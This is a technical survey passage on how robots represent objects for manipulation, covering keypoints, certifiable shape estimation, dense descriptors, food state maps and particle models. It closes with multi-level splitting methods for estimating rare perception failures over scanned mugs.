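The printed pegs had a clearance of 0.2 mm, while the typical keypoint error was about 5 mm. Force feedback compensated for most of the difference. In the trials with printed pegs, the average keypoint error was 4.3 mm when the insertion succeeded and 7.3 mm when it failed, and the largest error in a successful trial was about 6 mm. So keypoint accuracy still mattered, but the error could be much larger than the clearance.

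The remaining failure rates, 27% for the pegs and 45% for the USB drives, are far too high for everyday use. After the grasp, the method tracks the keypoints through the joint readings alone, so it also assumes that the object doesn't move in the gripper. Since a keypoint has no width, the controller can't detect that a peg is too big for its hole and would keep trying to insert it.

### Shape as a mixture of library models

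Gao concluded that a parametric description of mugs, deformable templates included, would always miss some "adversarial mug". Another group at MIT takes the opposite view and describes the shape of a category with numbers. Shi, Yang and Carlone (2021), in *Optimal Pose and Shape Estimation for Category-level 3D Object Perception*, start from a library of K computer models of objects in the category. Each model has the same set of named points, so that point i is, say, the centre of the handle on all of them. They assume that the corresponding point on the new object is a weighted average,

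s_i = c_1 b_i^1 + … + c_K b_i^K,

where b_i^k is point i on model k, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

Suppose the library holds our reference mug, 12 cm tall with its handle at 6 cm, and a second mug, 8 cm tall with its handle at 4 cm. The reference mug at 70% scale is then a mixture of the two with weights 0.1 and 0.9, since 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.4 cm and 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2 cm. A narrow mug 12 cm tall with its handle at 4 cm is not a mixture of these two, so the library would need a third model. The state of one motionless mug is now its pose plus K weights, and a tester who accepts the library can search over these numbers.

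To find the numbers from detected 3D keypoints y_i, the solver minimises

Σ w_i ‖y_i − (R s_i + t)‖²

over the rotation R, the position t and the weights c inside s_i. The factor w_i is larger for keypoints with less measurement noise. This problem is hard because the average of two rotation matrices is generally not a rotation, and a solver that improves its answer step by step can get stuck in a poor one.

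Shi and colleagues first use formulas that give the best t and c for any R, which leaves only R to find. They then solve an easier problem that allows all rotations and some other matrices. The lowest objective value in this larger set can't be above the lowest among rotations. So if the best matrix in the larger set is a rotation, no other rotation does better, and the solver returns this fact as a certificate of optimality. *A Certifiable Algorithm for Simultaneous Shape Estimation and Object Tracking* (2024) extends the method to moving objects and broadens "certifiable" to include algorithms that can only bound how far their answer is from the best one.

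Estimating an object's shape and pose has become very fast. *Category-Level Object Shape and Pose Estimation in Less Than a Millisecond* (Shaikewitz, Nguyen and Carlone, 2025) describes a step-by-step method that takes about 100 microseconds per step to find a solution, then checks whether it is the best one. If the check fails, the robot can start again from another guess or take a new image.

The certificate proves that no other pose and mixture fits the detected keypoints better, given the assumed noise, but not that the keypoints are correct. In the case of the upside-down mug, where the network confused the top with the base, the best fit to the detected keypoints would be an upside-down mug. If the handle is halfway up, this fit is exact, and the solver could certify it.

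The library must also span the category, and every model in it needs the same points, so a library of mugs with one handle has no point for a second handle. Shi, Yang and Carlone (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Category-level Perception*, argue that computer models are usually available because manufacturers use them to design products. This is plausible for the cars in their experiments but less so for a handmade mug. They also note that researchers use "category-level" in different senses, and that in theirs the test objects can be the same as those seen in training.

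In practice, even the restriction to mixtures is loose. Shaikewitz and colleagues follow the earlier work in dropping the requirement that each weight be between 0 and 1, and add a small penalty on large weights. With weights of 1.5 and −0.5, our two-mug library produces a mug 14 cm tall, taller than either model. Allowing such weights may help with an unusual mug, but a certified shape can then lie outside the range of the library. The penalty also matters when there are three keypoints per mug and more than three models, because the data do not determine the weights without it.

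Grossly wrong keypoints are less of a problem if they contradict one another. Shi and colleagues check whether small groups of keypoints could belong to one object from the library, and keep the largest consistent set. With this step, their 3D solver tolerated 70 to 90% wrong keypoints, but the version for images without depth tolerated only 10%. A swapped top and base could pass such a check, because the two errors are consistent with each other.

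Another kind of certificate compares the result with the measurements. *CRISP* (2024) describes a shape by a learned code instead of library weights and checks whether the points measured by the depth camera lie close to the estimated surface. The system then trains further on the estimates that pass. *Part-wise Certified State Estimation of Articulated Objects from Passive Stereo* (2026) also checks estimates against the measurements, but for objects with moving parts, and uses only the parts that pass to guide the estimate for the next frame. Such checks would catch many wrong keypoints that a certificate of optimality lets through. But if the mug is a plain cylinder and its handle is hidden, the measurements fit both orientations, so these checks could also pass the upside-down mug.

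### How much of the image to throw away

kPAM keeps three points of a mug and ignores everything else once it has found them. Gao considers this the reason why it works on new objects. A planner that never receives a mug's colour can't be misled by it. An engineer can also use the choice of keypoints to tell the system which parts of an object matter. A policy trained on images has to work this out from examples with many different objects.

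Gao also reports the opposing view that a robot should use everything in the raw image because more information does no harm. This is right in principle, because a policy that receives the image could compute the keypoints itself. The best possible image policy is therefore at least as good as the best keypoint policy. The disagreement is about how much training data it takes to get close to that best image policy.

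Some tasks require information that keypoints discard. A full mug has the same keypoints as an empty one, but the robot should not tip the full one over. kPAM also uses the depth measurements to find a grip, and its successor adds a completed 3D shape to avoid collisions. Testing also needs details that keypoints leave out, such as texture.

In the more recent *AFFORD2ACT* (Singh, Torshizi and colleagues, 2025), the policy receives only 19 points in the image, up to 15 on the object and four on the gripper, or 38 coordinates in total. Nobody labels the points by hand. One pretrained model takes a prompt such as "pour" and marks the region of the object that matters for that action. A second picks points in the region and finds the matching points on other objects, and a third tracks them as the robot moves. A small network then learns how to move the gripper from 40 human demonstrations per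 task, so the engineers don't write a cost function either.

The researchers tested the policy on six tasks with a real arm, including pouring, cutting and stirring. It succeeded in 92% of trials with the objects from training. The success rates under new conditions were as follows:

- 84% with new objects of the same category;
- 82% with new categories that share a functional part with the training objects, such as a different kind of blade;
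- 84% with new backgrounds or lighting;
- 78% with distractors, such as clutter or a person moving nearby.

With 20 trials per task, the two-point differences mean little, but the drop from 92% to an average of 82% is probably real.

The keypoint policy did better than three others that learned from colour images, from images with depth, or from a full map of the relevant region. Its lead grew with fewer demonstrations, as we would expect if discarding information mainly reduces the amount of training data needed. The image policy grasped the object in 24% of trials with familiar objects, compared with 88% for the keypoint policy, and sometimes began to pour before it was holding anything.

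This comparison somewhat favours points over images. The three models that found the points were pretrained on large datasets and used the full image. The colour and depth policies were small networks that had to learn both vision and control from 40 demonstrations. We can't tell from this experiment how 19 points would compare with a large pretrained policy that acts on images directly.

Singh and colleagues provide good evidence that the choice of points matters. They kept the number of points and the network the same and changed only how they selected the points. Points from anywhere on the object worked less well than points from the region relevant to the action, which did about as well as points an expert picked by hand. The network also learned to weight the points differently at different stages of a task. When they gave all the points equal weight, success fell from 92% to 52%.

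Another option is to learn which keypoints to use while learning the policy, as the 2025 method ATK does. Singh and colleagues say this also gives a compact description but can tie the points to the training data.

Singh and colleagues found that the main failures arose in constructing the state, before the policy chose an action. Most often, the first model marked the wrong region, which in one stirring trial made the gripper collide with the spatula. In other trials, a tracked point drifted when the object moved, or the second model matched a point to the wrong part of a new object. The policy can't detect these errors because it doesn't receive the image. The gripper can also cover the handle, which hides the handle's keypoints from the single camera.

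Some failures don't fit this pattern. With familiar objects, the policy often failed at the last moment, when the object slipped or the contact was slightly off. In Gao's simulations of kPAM, planning and execution failed much more often than keypoint detection. Those simulations used only mugs and had none of the clutter or passers-by that caused errors in the newer system.

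## Dense representations of objects and food

kPAM's few hand-labelled points leave out most of a mug's shape, including the parts that could hit a shelf. A dense representation keeps much more of the object, and nobody has to choose points in advance, but the robot often has to reduce it to a few numbers again before it can act.

### A descriptor for every pixel

*Dense Object Nets* (Florence, Manuelli and Tedrake, 2018) trains a network to give every pixel of a colour image a *descriptor*, a short list of D numbers that should identify one physical point on the object. For example, the tip of a toy's tail should get nearly the same descriptor whether the camera sees it from the left or the right, and even after someone bends the tail, while the toy's ear should get a different one.

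Training uses pairs of images of the same scene. Pixel u in the first image and pixel v in the second are a match if they show the same physical point, and a non-match otherwise. If d(u, v) is the distance between their descriptors, the network minimises the sum of two terms:

L_match = average of d(u, v)² over the matches

L_non-match = average of max(0, M − d(u, v))² over the non-matches

The first term falls as matching descriptors get closer. The second penalises non-matching descriptors that are closer than a margin M and is zero for the rest. With M = 0.5, a match at distance 0.2 contributes 0.04, a non-match at distance 0.1 contributes 0.16, and a non-match at distance 0.7 contributes nothing. Without the second term, the network could give every pixel the same descriptor and reach a loss of zero.

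During training, the share of non-matches inside the margin soon drops well below 1%. Averaging the second term over all non-matches would then make it more than a hundred times smaller than averaging over only those inside the margin, which are the ones still to be pushed apart. Florence and colleagues therefore divide by the number inside the margin.

Nobody has to label the matches, because they are computed from the same kind of 3D reconstruction that kPAM uses for its labels. Each reconstruction requires a scan of about 70 seconds. To find the match of a pixel, the software follows its line of sight to the reconstructed surface and projects that point into the other image, unless something blocks the view. Each training step uses about a million pairs of pixels. Training takes about 13 minutes on one graphics card, or about 20 minutes including the scans. The team did this for 47 objects,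 including soft toys, and for three classes: shoes, hats and mugs.

Because each match comes from a single scene, the network can learn to identify a point by its surroundings. For some objects with little texture, it learned which side was closest to the table. The team prevented this by replacing the background at random and rotating the images.

When the researchers trained one network on several shoes, the heels of different shoes got similar descriptors, which surprised them because nothing in the loss requires this. Training on six hats was enough for the network to work on unseen hats, including a blue one, though none of the six was blue. This did not work for two toy figures whose shapes differed too much. If the robot has to tell one shoe from another, an additional loss can treat all pairs of pixels from different objects as non-matches.

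### Grasping a shoe by the heel

To have the robot pick up shoes by the heel, a person clicks on the heel in one reference image.

1. It stores the descriptor of the clicked pixel u.
2. The robot photographs a new shoe from a few fixed positions, and the network computes the descriptors.
3. The software picks the pixel v with the smallest d(u, v). If even this distance is above a threshold, it reports that there is no match.
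4. The depth image and the camera's position turn v into a 3D point.
5. A planner samples random grasps around this point, discards those that would collide with the measured surface, and picks the one whose fingers would press most squarely on opposite sides.

Three numbers per pixel were usually enough for a single object, which comes to 921,600 numbers for a 640 × 480 image. After the third step, the robot uses only the two coordinates of one pixel. Gao concludes that the real object representation in this task is a 2D keypoint, and that the descriptors are an intermediate stage. The gripper's orientation comes from the depth measurements in the last step, not from the descriptors.

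Descriptors provide keypoints without a labelled dataset. After training, a person can pick any visible point with one click, whereas kPAM needs new labels and further training for each new keypoint. However, kPAM can use points that don't correspond to any pixel, such as the centre of a mug's handle, which is usually in the hole.

To measure accuracy, Florence and colleagues had people mark the same point on an object in two images that showed it in different positions. In 93% of the image pairs, the network's best match was within 104 pixels of the true point, or 13% of the image diagonal. This is a loose criterion, because the object could cover as few as 1,000 to 10,000 pixels, and even a square of 10,000 pixels is only 100 pixels wide.

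A tester has to vary the scene rather than the descriptors, because the network would never output most lists of 921,600 numbers for a real photograph. The camera position is the easiest thing to vary. The 3D reconstruction gives the true match for every viewpoint in a scan, so the distance between the predicted and true pixels can serve as a risk function without any labelling. Deformations such as bending the toy's tail are realistic but harder to test, because the old reconstruction no longer gives the true match and people have to mark it. With a new shoe, people first have to agree on which point of a sandal corresponds to the heel of a boot.

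### Hidden points and close-ups

A colour image has no pixels for surfaces that face away from the camera. If the heel is hidden, the closest descriptor belongs to another point, and only the threshold in the third step can prevent a wrong grasp.

von Hartz, Chisari and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Multi-Object Keypoints for Robotic Manipulation*, found that the descriptors also worked badly in close-ups if the training images did not include any. This matters for a camera on the wrist, which approaches the object with the gripper. They trained the network on views from different distances and on scenes in which objects partly hid each other. They then trained policies on keypoints from the descriptors and compared them with policies that learned directly from images. The table gives the success rates in simulation, with 200 trials per entry.

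| Task | Images | Descriptor keypoints | True keypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a microwave | 61.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| Take the lid off a pan | 31.5% | 80% | 99% |
| Put a phone on its base | 42% | 64% | 72% |
| Put rubbish in a bin | 24.5% | 59% | 88.5% |

The last column uses the exact keypoints from the simulator, so we can estimate how many failures are due to vision. In the bin task, better keypoints would raise success by about 30 points. In the phone task, most failures would remain, because many starting positions were hard even for the person who gave the demonstrations.

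In the microwave task, the descriptor keypoints did better than the true ones. *The Treachery of Images* (2023) reports a similar effect with an improved method and attributes it to slight noise, which makes a policy more robust when there are few demonstrations. In the same paper, visual clutter made the keypoint policy fail the bin task completely when it had only the wrist camera.

Symmetry is a more fundamental problem. In a close-up of a round lid, many points on the rim look the same, so no descriptor computed from that image alone can tell them apart. Von Hartz and colleagues suggest also giving the network earlier images. They also propose using the descriptor distance to measure certainty, so that the robot can ignore uncertain keypoints.

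### Task maps from pretrained vision models

Florence and colleagues had to scan each object or class before the robot could use it. Large vision models, trained in advance on very many images, already produce features for each part of an image. *UAD* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one of these models, DINOv2, with its weights unchanged, and adds a small network that takes the features and an instruction such as "grasp the watering can". The network outputs a map A with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where a high value means the pixel belongs to the part the instruction is about.

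Other models produce the labels for this small network. Software renders 14 views of a 3D object, combines their DINOv2 features on the object's surface and groups surface points with similar features into regions. GPT-4o, a model that processes images and text, then proposes tasks for the object and picks the region each task requires. Each surface point gets a value based on how similar its features are to the region's average. The training set contained 667 instructions and 206 objects from 76 categories, with no human labels.

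The policy receives this map instead of the colours, along with depth, the 3D position of each pixel and the robot's state. It learned each task from ten demonstrations. In three simulated tasks, it handled new objects and instructions better than policies that received colour images or unprocessed features from DINOv2 and other pretrained models. For example, it inserted white markers after training only on black ones. On a real arm, it averaged 73% success over three tasks with ten trials each.

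The maps were more accurate on rendered images of single objects than on photographs of real robot scenes. Tang and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a random pixel inside the correct region gets a higher value than one outside it. This was at least 0.92 on the rendered images and 0.84 on the photographs, where an existing model that marks objects named in a text did practically as well, at 0.836. UAD's advantage may therefore be more in marking small parts precisely, such as thin drawer handles, than in finding the right region in general.

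In their tests, Tang and colleagues varied the object's pose, the individual object, its category and the instruction, one at a time. Only the pose has an obvious numerical range. For the new categories, they chose objects that the robot handles in the same way, such as a can in place of a bottle. This is a sensible way to isolate vision, but a kitchen also contains objects that need a different motion, which the map doesn't provide.

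A tester could also keep the scene fixed and change the words. "Pour the water" and "tip the jug" should give nearly the same map, so a large difference would reveal an error without any labels. Placing two identical mugs side by side would test whether the added network can single out "the left mug". It applies the same calculation at every pixel, so it can do this only if the DINOv2 features contain enough information about position.

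### Collisions and grasps need the whole shape

A map on the image describes only the surfaces the camera sees. The back of a mug can also hit a shelf, so to rule out a collision, the planner needs the distance between the mug's entire surface and everything nearby. A stable grasp also depends on hidden surfaces, because one finger often touches the side facing away from the camera. To decide whether an object will stand where the robot puts it, the planner needs the part of the object's surface that it will rest on.

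Gao's kPAM-SC (SC stands for shape completion) therefore combines keypoints with a complete 3D shape. A network receives a colour and depth image and predicts which small cubes of space the object fills, including those the camera can't see. Software turns the filled cubes into a set of points or a surface mesh. The training data came from scans of 12 shoes and 21 mugs, this time without human labels.

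The planner then looks for a whole trajectory, a series of configurations X_1, …, X_T of the robot and the objects. The keypoints define the goal at the last step, as in kPAM. The complete shape gives a constraint at every step t,

distance between bodies i and j in X_t ≥ δ_safe,

for each relevant pair of bodies, such as the mug and the box it goes into. With this constraint, the planner can find its own way around obstacles, so engineers don't have to specify intermediate positions by hand, as they did for kPAM's mug rack.

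Gao tested the system with 8 shoes and 10 mugs, in 50 trials per task. It failed 14 times at putting shoes on a shelf, 10 times at putting mugs in a box and 15 times at hanging mugs on a rack. In 31 of these 39 failures, the planner found no trajectory, mostly because its optimiser got stuck in a poor solution. These failures are inconvenient but safe, since the robot doesn't move. Failures where the system reports a valid plan and the robot then hits something are more dangerous. In the box task, this happened in 38% of trials when the planner used a pose and a fixed template, in 18% with keypoints alone and in 2% with the completed shape.

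The 2% rate is one collision in 50 trials, so the true rate could be as high as about 9% (95% confidence). The difference from the template method, which had 19 collisions, is still far too large to be due to chance.

The constraint keeps the completed shape at least δ_safe away from the obstacle, but the real mug may differ from that shape. If every point of the real mug lies within ε of some point of the completed one, the real mug stays at least δ_safe − ε away. If δ_safe is 1 cm and ε is 4 mm, at least 6 mm remain. But if the network leaves out a hidden handle that sticks out 3 cm, ε is about 3 cm and the guarantee is lost. The constraint also applies only at the T steps, so the mug could hit a thin obstacle between two of them.

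Errors that fill in empty space reduce the robot's chance of success rather than its safety. For example, if the network fills in the hole of a mug's handle, the planner will find no way to hang the mug on a peg.

A tester can measure ε directly on scanned objects, whose full shape is known. For each scan, the tester renders the mug from many viewpoints, lets the network complete the shape and compares the result with the scan. Viewpoints and obstructions are easy to vary, and a viewpoint is realistic if the robot's camera could reach it. The shape is harder to vary because a random change to the filled cubes rarely produces another mug.

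### Food as a map of changed and unchanged parts

Moving a mug doesn't change its shape, but mashing a banana does, and the banana's pose hardly matters to whether the job is done. *Mash, Spread, Slice! Learning to Manipulate Object States via Visual Spatial Progress* (Mandikal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes food with a map that marks each pixel as unchanged food, changed food or background. For bread, "changed" means covered with sauce, and for a banana it means mashed. The robot doesn't need a list of pieces, so it doesn't matter how many there are.

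The SPARTA system makes the map with pretrained models. One model outlines the food in the first image and divides it into regions, and GPT-4o identifies which regions have changed. Because GPT-4o takes about five seconds per image, a faster model tracks the regions from one image to the next in about 0.2 seconds. The robot lifts the tool after each action so that it doesn't hide the food from the camera.

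The policy receives the current and past maps and the position of the robot's hand. It chooses only where to move the tool next, and a fixed routine then makes a brush stroke, presses down or cuts. The team trained the policy by *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy improves by trial and error to increase a reward. The main part of the reward after each action is

r = (newly changed area) / (unchanged area before the action).

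The reward for a stroke is the fraction of the remaining bare area that it covers. If 60 cm² of a slice of bread is bare and a stroke covers 15 cm² of it, the reward is 15/60 = 0.25. A second stroke over the same place earns nothing. When only 20 cm² is left, covering 5 cm² also earns 0.25, so small gaps remain worth filling. The robot gets an additional reward for finishing, which means changing more than 95% of the food.

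The team trained on the real robot, without demonstrations or a simulator. Training took about three hours for spreading and about an hour and a half each for mashing and slicing, for which the team used clay instead of food. They also tried an untrained greedy version that compares eight directions and moves towards the one with the most unchanged pixels.

Mandikal and colleagues tested both versions on ten real objects, some new to the policy, and compared the results with those of random actions and two policies trained on other rewards. One of these policies got a reward only when GPT-4o judged the task complete, and the other got its reward from LIV, a pretrained model that compares the image with a description of the goal. The table shows how much of the food's area had changed by the end, averaged over the objects for each task.

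| Method | Spreading | Slicing | Mashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 29% | 14% | 19% |
| Reward only at completion | 11% | 9% | 12% |
| LIV reward | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| SPARTA, greedy | 51% | 61% | 73% |
| SPARTA, trained | 56% | 71% | 70% |

The two policies trained with other rewards did worse than random actions. Mandikal and colleagues explain that weak or unstable rewards can lead a policy to learn useless behaviour. The greedy version does well at mashing because the masher is large and symmetric, so small errors in its position matter little. Training helps more with a brush or a knife.

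Even so, the best average for any single object was 78%, well below the 95% that counts as finished. The robot had only ten actions for spreading and five for the other tasks, so it might do better with more actions.

A separate test supports the choice of state. The team started with partly finished food and compared the greedy version, which had the full map, with a version given only the food's outline. The outline version often went over parts that were already done, and the greedy version covered new area three times as efficiently.

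However, the map is only part of a state by our definition, because it isn't enough to predict what happens next. A potato with a mashed top and a solid core can look fully mashed from above. How far a brush stroke spreads the sauce depends on how much is left on the brush, which the map doesn't show, and the team had the robot refill the brush every two steps. The map also has no separate label for hands. A person's fingers next to the cucumber would be labeled as background, so we can't use the map to write a cost function that keeps the knife away from them.

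A tester can vary the food's outline and its starting pattern of changed and unchanged parts. Realistic patterns consist of patches that a brush or masher could have left, rather than a random mix of single pixels, which would not occur in a kitchen. The outline is especially important to test, because Mandikal and colleagues report that a policy trained on rectangular slices may struggle with a round tortilla.

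Because mashing and slicing are irreversible, the tester can also check the map without labels. If the map shows a region going from mashed back to unmashed, the vision system has made a mistake, either now or earlier. The area still unchanged at the end can serve as a risk function for the quality of the work, but safety around the knife needs a separate risk function.

### Particles and graphs for dough and piles

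SPARTA's map records what has changed, but a robot shaping dough also has to predict how the dough will move. *Modeling of Deformable Objects for Robotic Manipulation* (2020) explains why this is harder than for a rigid object. The forces on a rigid object add up, and the result is a sequence of poses, whereas each part of the dough can move differently when a robot presses on it.

One common solution is to describe the dough by a few hundred *particles*, points spread through its volume or over its surface. Connecting each particle to its neighbours gives a graph. A neural network can then learn the dynamics f from examples of how the dough reacted to earlier actions. In a simple version, particle i moves by

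Δp_i = φ(u_i, Σ_j ψ(p_j − p_i)),

where the sum runs over its neighbours j and u_i describes the tool's motion relative to the particle. The function ψ computes the influence of one neighbour, and φ combines these influences with the effect of the tool. Both are small neural networks, and all the particles share them, so the same model can take 300 particles or 3,000. To plan, the robot predicts the results of many possible actions and chooses the one that brings the particles closest to the desired shape.

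This description handles cutting well. When a knife divides the dough, the particles stay the same and only the connections across the cut disappear. The length of x_world doesn't change, whereas a state that listed a pose for every piece would get longer.

*Combining Self-Organizing and Graph Neural Networks for Modeling Deformable Objects in Robotic Manipulation* (Valencia and Payeur, 2020) trains a graph model on colour and depth data. The model estimates an object's current shape and predicts how that shape will change, without prior information about the object's shape or material.

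In *A Review of Learning-Based Dynamics Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Ai, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2025) cover the wider field, including recent successes with deformable objects, granular materials and packing. They write that models based on physical laws often generalise well but typically require the full state, which can be impossible to get from sensors in a real kitchen. Learned models can work with whatever description the sensors provide. The choice of description determines the model's *inductive bias*, the assumptions it relies on where it has no data.

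According to *Paper Notes* (2026), an online summary of the review, the descriptions range in increasing order of structure from pixels through latent states, 3D particles and keypoints to states that list separate objects. The review compares them by how hard they are to perceive, how much data the model needs, how well it generalises, how easily people can interpret it and how much computation robot control requires.

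If a robot represents a chopped onion as pixels, it needs no perception step, but its model has to learn from examples that a piece still exists when the knife hides it. Particles build in the assumption that material persists and mostly affects what is near it, so the model has less to learn. But the robot has to estimate particles that the camera can't see. A list of objects makes prediction easiest if the robot can separate and track every piece, which is rarely practical for chopped onion.

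*Keypoints into the Future* (2020) uses keypoints in its learned dynamics model and tracks them with dense descriptors. One stated advantage is that people can interpret the keypoints, so they can analyse the vision system separately from the predictions. Particles also allow this. If the robot misjudges the dough, a tester can compare the estimated particles with a scan to see whether the error began in the estimate or in the prediction.

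The tester can also vary the positions of the particles, but moving each one independently would scatter them instead of reshaping the dough. A realistic variation has to keep the volume the same and leave the dough resting on the table. The simplest way to do this is to start with a ball of dough in a simulator, then press, roll and cut it at random. For rice, the tester can pour simulated grains from different heights, which avoids piles too steep to stand.

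The same physical conditions can expose errors in the learned model. A 500 cm³ ball of dough, rolled into a disc 1 cm thick, has a radius of about 12.6 cm. If the model predicts a radius of 15 cm at that thickness, the predicted disc contains about 200 cm³ too much dough.

The material's properties also need a range. Stiff and soft dough can have identical particles but react differently to the same push, so x_world must also include stiffness and, for rice, the friction between grains. The camera can't measure these values directly, and the tester has to decide which are usual in a kitchen.

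## Testing against object shapes and textures that have no parameters

kPAM can place a mug it knows only as three points, so Gao first planned to test it over the same keypoints. For a cardboard box this would work. Eight corner points determine the whole shape, and a tester who moves them within some range gets every box in that range. Three points determine much less of a mug.

Three keypoints don't give the simulator enough information to render an image of the mug. For each set of keypoints, the tester would also have to choose a wall thickness, a handle shape and a glaze, and the result would depend on these choices. If the tester always scaled the same white porcelain mug to fit, the test would cover mugs of many heights but no glass mugs or mugs with a flat tab for a handle, and those may be the ones the detector fails on. Gao gave up the plan because the geometry that keypoints leave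 out might affect robustness.

Texture can matter as much as shape. In *Tex3D* (2026), optimised surface patterns on objects raised the failure rates of four robot policies that act on camera images. In control experiments, most of the effect came from the patterns and not from ordinary changes of colour. These patterns do not change a mug's keypoints, so a test that varies only the keypoints would miss the problem.

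### Grids and images that contain every mug

Shapes and textures that have no parameters can be described in full, with a grid of small cubes for the shape and an image wrapped around the object for the texture. Gao calls this over-parameterisation because it uses far more numbers than are needed to describe how mugs differ.

A grid with 32 cubes along each side has 32,768 cubes. If each cube is either filled or empty, the number of possible grids has almost 10,000 digits, and hardly any of these grids look like a mug. Textures have the same problem, since a search over all of them can find patterns that no manufacturer would print.

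To use such a grid as an input domain, the tester would need a probability density that is high for realistic mugs and close to zero for everything else. Nobody can write this density down, but each mug that people collect and scan is a sample from it. Gao's method uses such samples directly. It also relies on an older method for estimating the probability of rare failures, which was designed for situations that can vary continuously.

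### Multi-level splitting

Suppose a detector fails in 6.71 × 10⁻⁵ of situations, or about one in 14,900. *Multi-level splitting*, which dates from 1951, replaces this rare event with a series of more common ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applied it to neural networks, and *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applied it to self-driving cars.

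The method uses increasing risk levels r_1 < r_2 < … < r_K, where r_K is the failure threshold. A situation that reaches r_2 has also reached r_1, and so on up to r_K, so the failure rate is a product:

p_failure = P[r(X) ≥ r_1] × P[r(X) ≥ r_2 | r(X) ≥ r_1] × … × P[r(X) ≥ r_K | r(X) ≥ r_{K−1}].

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor after the first is the probability that a situation that has reached one level also reaches the next. If the levels are closely spaced, every factor is large enough to estimate by counting.

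1. Draw 1,000 situations from the prior distribution, run the system in each and record the risk.
2. Set the next level at the risk that the top 10% of the situations reach. If this is above the failure threshold, use the threshold instead.
3. Record the share of situations at or above the level. Stop if the level is the threshold.
4. Discard the situations below the level and copy the others until there are 1,000 again.
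5. Let each copy take a random walk that never drops below the level, then return to step 2.

The estimate is the product of the recorded shares. The tester sets each level from a quantile of the current risks because, if the levels were fixed in advance, all 1,000 situations could fall short of the next level, which would make the estimate zero.

As an invented example, let the risk be the distance between the detected and true positions of a mug's handle, with failure at 4 cm.

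| Level | Share at or above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 cm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2.6 cm | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3.2 cm | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 3.7 cm | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 4.0 cm (failure) | 0.671 | 6.71 × 10⁻⁵ |

The random walks are necessary because, after the copying, the 1,000 situations are only 100 different ones. At each step, the walk proposes a new situation x′ close to the current situation x, for example by sliding the mug 2 mm and dimming the lamp a little. The system runs in x′. If the risk there is below the level, the walk stays where it is. Otherwise it moves to x′ with probability

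A = min(1, p(x′) g(x | x′) / (p(x) g(x′ | x))).

Here p is the prior density and g(x′ | x) is the density of proposing x′ from x. If the proposals come from a Gaussian centred on the current situation, the two g terms are equal and cancel. A situation that is 0.6 times as likely as the current one is then accepted 60% of the time. After enough steps, this rule makes the walk visit the situations above the level in proportion to their prior probability, as the next factor in the product requires.

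The method saves runs because risk tends to change gradually between similar situations. If the detector is off by 3.7 cm for one mug position, it will often be off by at least about that much a few millimetres away. With 20 steps per walk, the example takes 1,000 + 4 × 20,000 = 81,000 runs. If the walks are long enough to make the situations independent, the standard error is about 19% of the estimate, and plain random sampling would need about 408,000 runs for the same precision. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁸, the product of eight factors of 0.1, splitting takes 141,000 runs, while plain sampling takes about 1.4 billion for the same precision.

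These savings depend on a risk measure with intermediate values, which a test that returns only "passed" or "failed" doesn't provide. If the risk changes erratically from one situation to the next, the walk has no useful direction and does no better than random sampling. But the tester doesn't have to guess in advance where the failures lie. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* counts this as an advantage because the method can find several unrelated kinds of failure in one run.

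### Collected samples joined by a graph

To include shapes and textures, Gao divides a situation into two parts. The part x contains everything with natural parameters, such as the mug's position, the camera's pose and the light, and has an ordinary probability density. The part y is a shape or texture from a collection y₁, …, y_M, in which each member has probability 1/M. The combination is a *semi-empirical distribution*, and the failure rate over it is

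p_failure = (1/M) Σ P[r(X, y_i) ≥ threshold],

where the sum runs over the M collected samples.

Every y_i comes from a real object, so nobody can dismiss a failure by saying that no such mug exists. The same approach would suit other systems. Gao's example is testing a self-driving car against all the clothes pedestrians might wear, which also have no natural parameters.

Treating the collection as an ordinary test set, and estimating the probability in the sum for one sample after another, takes a lot of computation when failures are rare. In Gao's experiments, a single sample took about 100 million evaluations of the network, so a collection of 10,000 would take a trillion. It would be better to concentrate on the samples most likely to cause failures, as multi-level splitting does for x. However, a random walk needs small steps, and a list of scanned mugs has none, so we can't use the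 risk for mug 17 to estimate the risk for mug 18.

Gao therefore trains a network to turn each sample into a short vector of features, and connects each sample to the samples with the nearest vectors. If training goes well, a dark mug's neighbours in the resulting graph are other dark mugs. At each step, the random walk now randomly either makes a small change to x or moves from y to one of its neighbours. The rest of the splitting procedure stays the same.

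The graph also helps when the tester only wants to find failures. The search records the highest risk found for each sample it visits. It selects a visited sample according to this risk, moves to a neighbour and searches over x there. If the detector fails to detect the handle of one black mug, the search soon moves to other black mugs.

The search uses the learned features only to suggest the next sample, and the simulator always renders a sample from the collection. If the network has grouped the mugs badly, the search takes longer, but the failures it finds still involve real mugs.

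### What the estimate converges to

Gao states that the estimated failure rate converges to the true one even though the graph uses learned features. Standard theory supports this if the walks run long enough to mix. They can mix only if every sample can be reached from every other, which a nearest-neighbour graph doesn't guarantee.

Each mug connects to its ten nearest neighbours, but a mug with two handles may not be among the ten nearest of any other mug. No connection then leads to it, and the method never tests it unless the initial random draw includes it. This matters because we most want to test the unusual mugs. Making every connection work in both directions solves this part of the problem.

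Even in a connected graph, the walk can get stuck because it must stay above the current level. Suppose the detector performs poorly on glass mugs and on black mugs, but performs well on all the mugs that connect these groups. At a high level, no walk can cross from one group to the other, so the estimate depends on how many copies were in each group when the path between them closed. Gao mentions a variant that also allows jumps to a random sample from the whole collection. This makes every sample reachable, but at a high level most jumps are rejected because they land on a sample with too little risk, so convergence can still be slow.

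The acceptance rule must also account for samples having different numbers of neighbours. If mug A has 10 neighbours and mug B has 20, and they are neighbours of each other, the walk proposes B from A one time in 10 and A from B one time in 20. The rule corrects for this by accepting only half the proposed moves from A to B, so that the walk visits both equally often. Gao's thesis prints the two g terms in the opposite order. This makes no difference for Gaussian steps, but on this graph a program that followed the printed formula would visit B four times as often as A.

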